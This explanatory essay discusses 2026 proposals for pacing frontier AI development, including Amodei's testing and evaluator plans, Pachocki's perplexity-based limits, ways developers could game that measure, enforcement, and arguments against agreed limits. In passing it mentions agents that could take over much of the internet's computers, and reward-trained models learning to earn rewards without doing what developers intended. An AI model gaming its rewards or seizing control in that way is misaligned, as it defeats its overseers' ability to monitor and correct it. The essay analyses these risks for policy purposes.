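A developer that also delays training and internal use puts itself at a greater competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In the race models discussed earlier, one developer's caution can give another the lead. This is why the heads of leading companies have begun to propose rules for all developers.

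In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recommended regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted this power limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism.

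The computing threshold is a weak point. 机器之心 quoted Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. A threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt these models, including some that advanced the frontier. As training methods improve, any fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

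The June plan also focuses on release. By September, Amodei had decided that testing finished models was not enough, because of the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In his first step, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. They would check whether a company kept its safety promises and examine training as well as finished models. Next, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step regardless of what others did.

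In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and control the pace of frontier development more broadly. He still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

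### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants limits that depend on a model's intelligence, regardless of how much computing it took to train. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, so a lower figure is better.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Suppose it assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens in a document. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. For *n* tokens, the calculation uses the *n*th root. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 here.

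On OpenAI's own code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*. If these are natural logarithms, they convert as follows:

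| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki does not know what the next abilities will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a replacement for monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning. Further limits and milestones would follow.

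On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this part of a larger plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their limits on how capable AI can be relative to people would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that they did not say where to set it.

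Perplexity has an advantage over a computing threshold because it falls when researchers find more efficient methods, even if they use no additional chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason but was not sure it was the right measure for setting a pace.

### What the limit would miss

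Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in December, but objected that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. That omission could be large. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress of those years, including reasoning models.

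Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the effect from models with published weights. Among reasoning models with equally good base models, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If a limit slowed the leading companies to the same degree, a year's progress would take them about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to these companies. They might also move researchers from pretraining to other work, which would shorten the delay.

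Kaplan also worried that developers would put that effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. A model trained by rewards can learn to earn them without doing what its developers wanted, so the limit could encourage the kind of misbehaviour that makes monitoring necessary.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own code, and their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit.

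Testers could solve this problem fairly easily by using the same unpublished text for every model and calculating the loss per character instead of per token. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could produce such a test. The test would need to be large, because Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide and OpenAI acknowledges that its own sample is small.

A harder problem is that developers could game the measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that, but a developer could be subtler. If a model with a loss of 0.69 gave one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its loss would rise to about 0.82. The model would then appear well short of Pachocki's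 window, and a little more training might restore its true level.

To catch such tricks, auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and retrain the model to bring out what the developer had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, because a developer might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train its model on something other than predicting the next token.

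Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it, because developers could fix its faults and add other limits later. But they also think that training after pretraining might already be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human, in which case a limit on perplexity alone could come too late to matter. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better pretraining methods, so that less progress accumulated.

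### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

Perplexity limits and Amodei's plans have different gaps.

| Proposal | What is measured | Who checks | After a breach | Developers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Four kinds of risk, in models above a computing threshold | A public agency or authorised private testers | The government can block or reverse a release | A coalition of democracies shares chips and denies them to adversaries |
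| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Safety practices, training processes and the pace of progress | Evaluators inside each company | Evaluators report incidents, and legislation would make the rules binding | Talks with China, alongside export controls |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Perplexity and other measures | Not specified | Not specified | Every frontier developer should join |

In a race, a promise to pause does little unless someone checks it, because each developer has reason to suspect the others of continuing in secret. Evaluators with employee-like access could see large training runs and read internal test results. They would find it much harder to enforce a ban on better methods, because researchers can come up with ideas without using any chips.

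Punishment matters as much as detection. If breaking a limit is worth $10 billion to a company and it has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter it. Blocking the model's release could deter the company without a fine if it makes its money from customers. But a company that broke the limit to speed up its own research would keep most of the benefit, so the power to stop training runs would be more useful in that case than the power to block releases.

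Altman said the companies agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to establish shared standards and best practices, and he thought perplexity could help. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki called for an agreed "stopping point". But until the developers choose a number for that point and someone to check it, a company can support the idea without having to slow down.

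### Developers outside the agreement

If only some developers agree to slow down, the others can catch up. Suppose the members of the agreement are eight months ahead and slow to half speed, while everyone else continues at full speed. The outsiders gain half a month every month and catch up after 16 months. By then, the members have made eight months of progress instead of 16, so the agreement has delayed the frontier by eight months.

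However much members slow down, the most total delay they can gain without losing the lead equals their initial lead. A smaller slowdown can last longer, but it does not increase the total. A lead of eight months would not give them the one or two years that Amodei hopes for.

Members could gain more time if the outsiders slowed down too. Export controls might slow them by limiting their access to chips. Developers who copy the leaders' methods, or train on their models' answers, would also have less to copy if the frontier moved more slowly. Amodei proposes both tighter controls on China and cooperation with it on safety, although each may make the other harder. He also welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is a much smaller step than an agreement to limit training.

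### The case against agreed limits

Someone can believe AI is very dangerous and still expect an agreement to make matters worse. The developers who join and submit to inspection slow down, while those who refuse or cheat narrow the gap. As the members' stored progress grows, they have more to gain by leaving. If the agreement then collapses, they resume the race with better methods and a smaller lead. In the meantime, people go without medicines and defences that better models might have provided. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, acknowledges that such delays can do harm.

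Companies could also use limits to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A common limit could preserve that lead by stopping rivals from catching up and overtaking. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. These are strong reasons not to let the leading companies write the rules, but weak reasons to oppose limits set by law. Karpf favours regulation over letting the industry police itself.

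Laws are slow to change. Amodei says that if Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements, it would very likely spend 95% of its compliance work on those that turned out to matter little, while the list missed some of the largest risks. The company could revise its own policy, but legislators would find it much harder to revise a law. A law could instead specify who inspects developers and who can stop them, and leave the technical limit to a body that can revise it.

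An agreement is most likely to collapse if it sets long, strict limits and has few members and no inspections. Collapse is much less likely if the slowdown is shorter than the members' lead, evaluators can see how much unreleased progress each company has built up, and there is a plan to release that progress in steps. Such a slowdown would give safety researchers months, so its value would depend on whether they could learn enough in that time.
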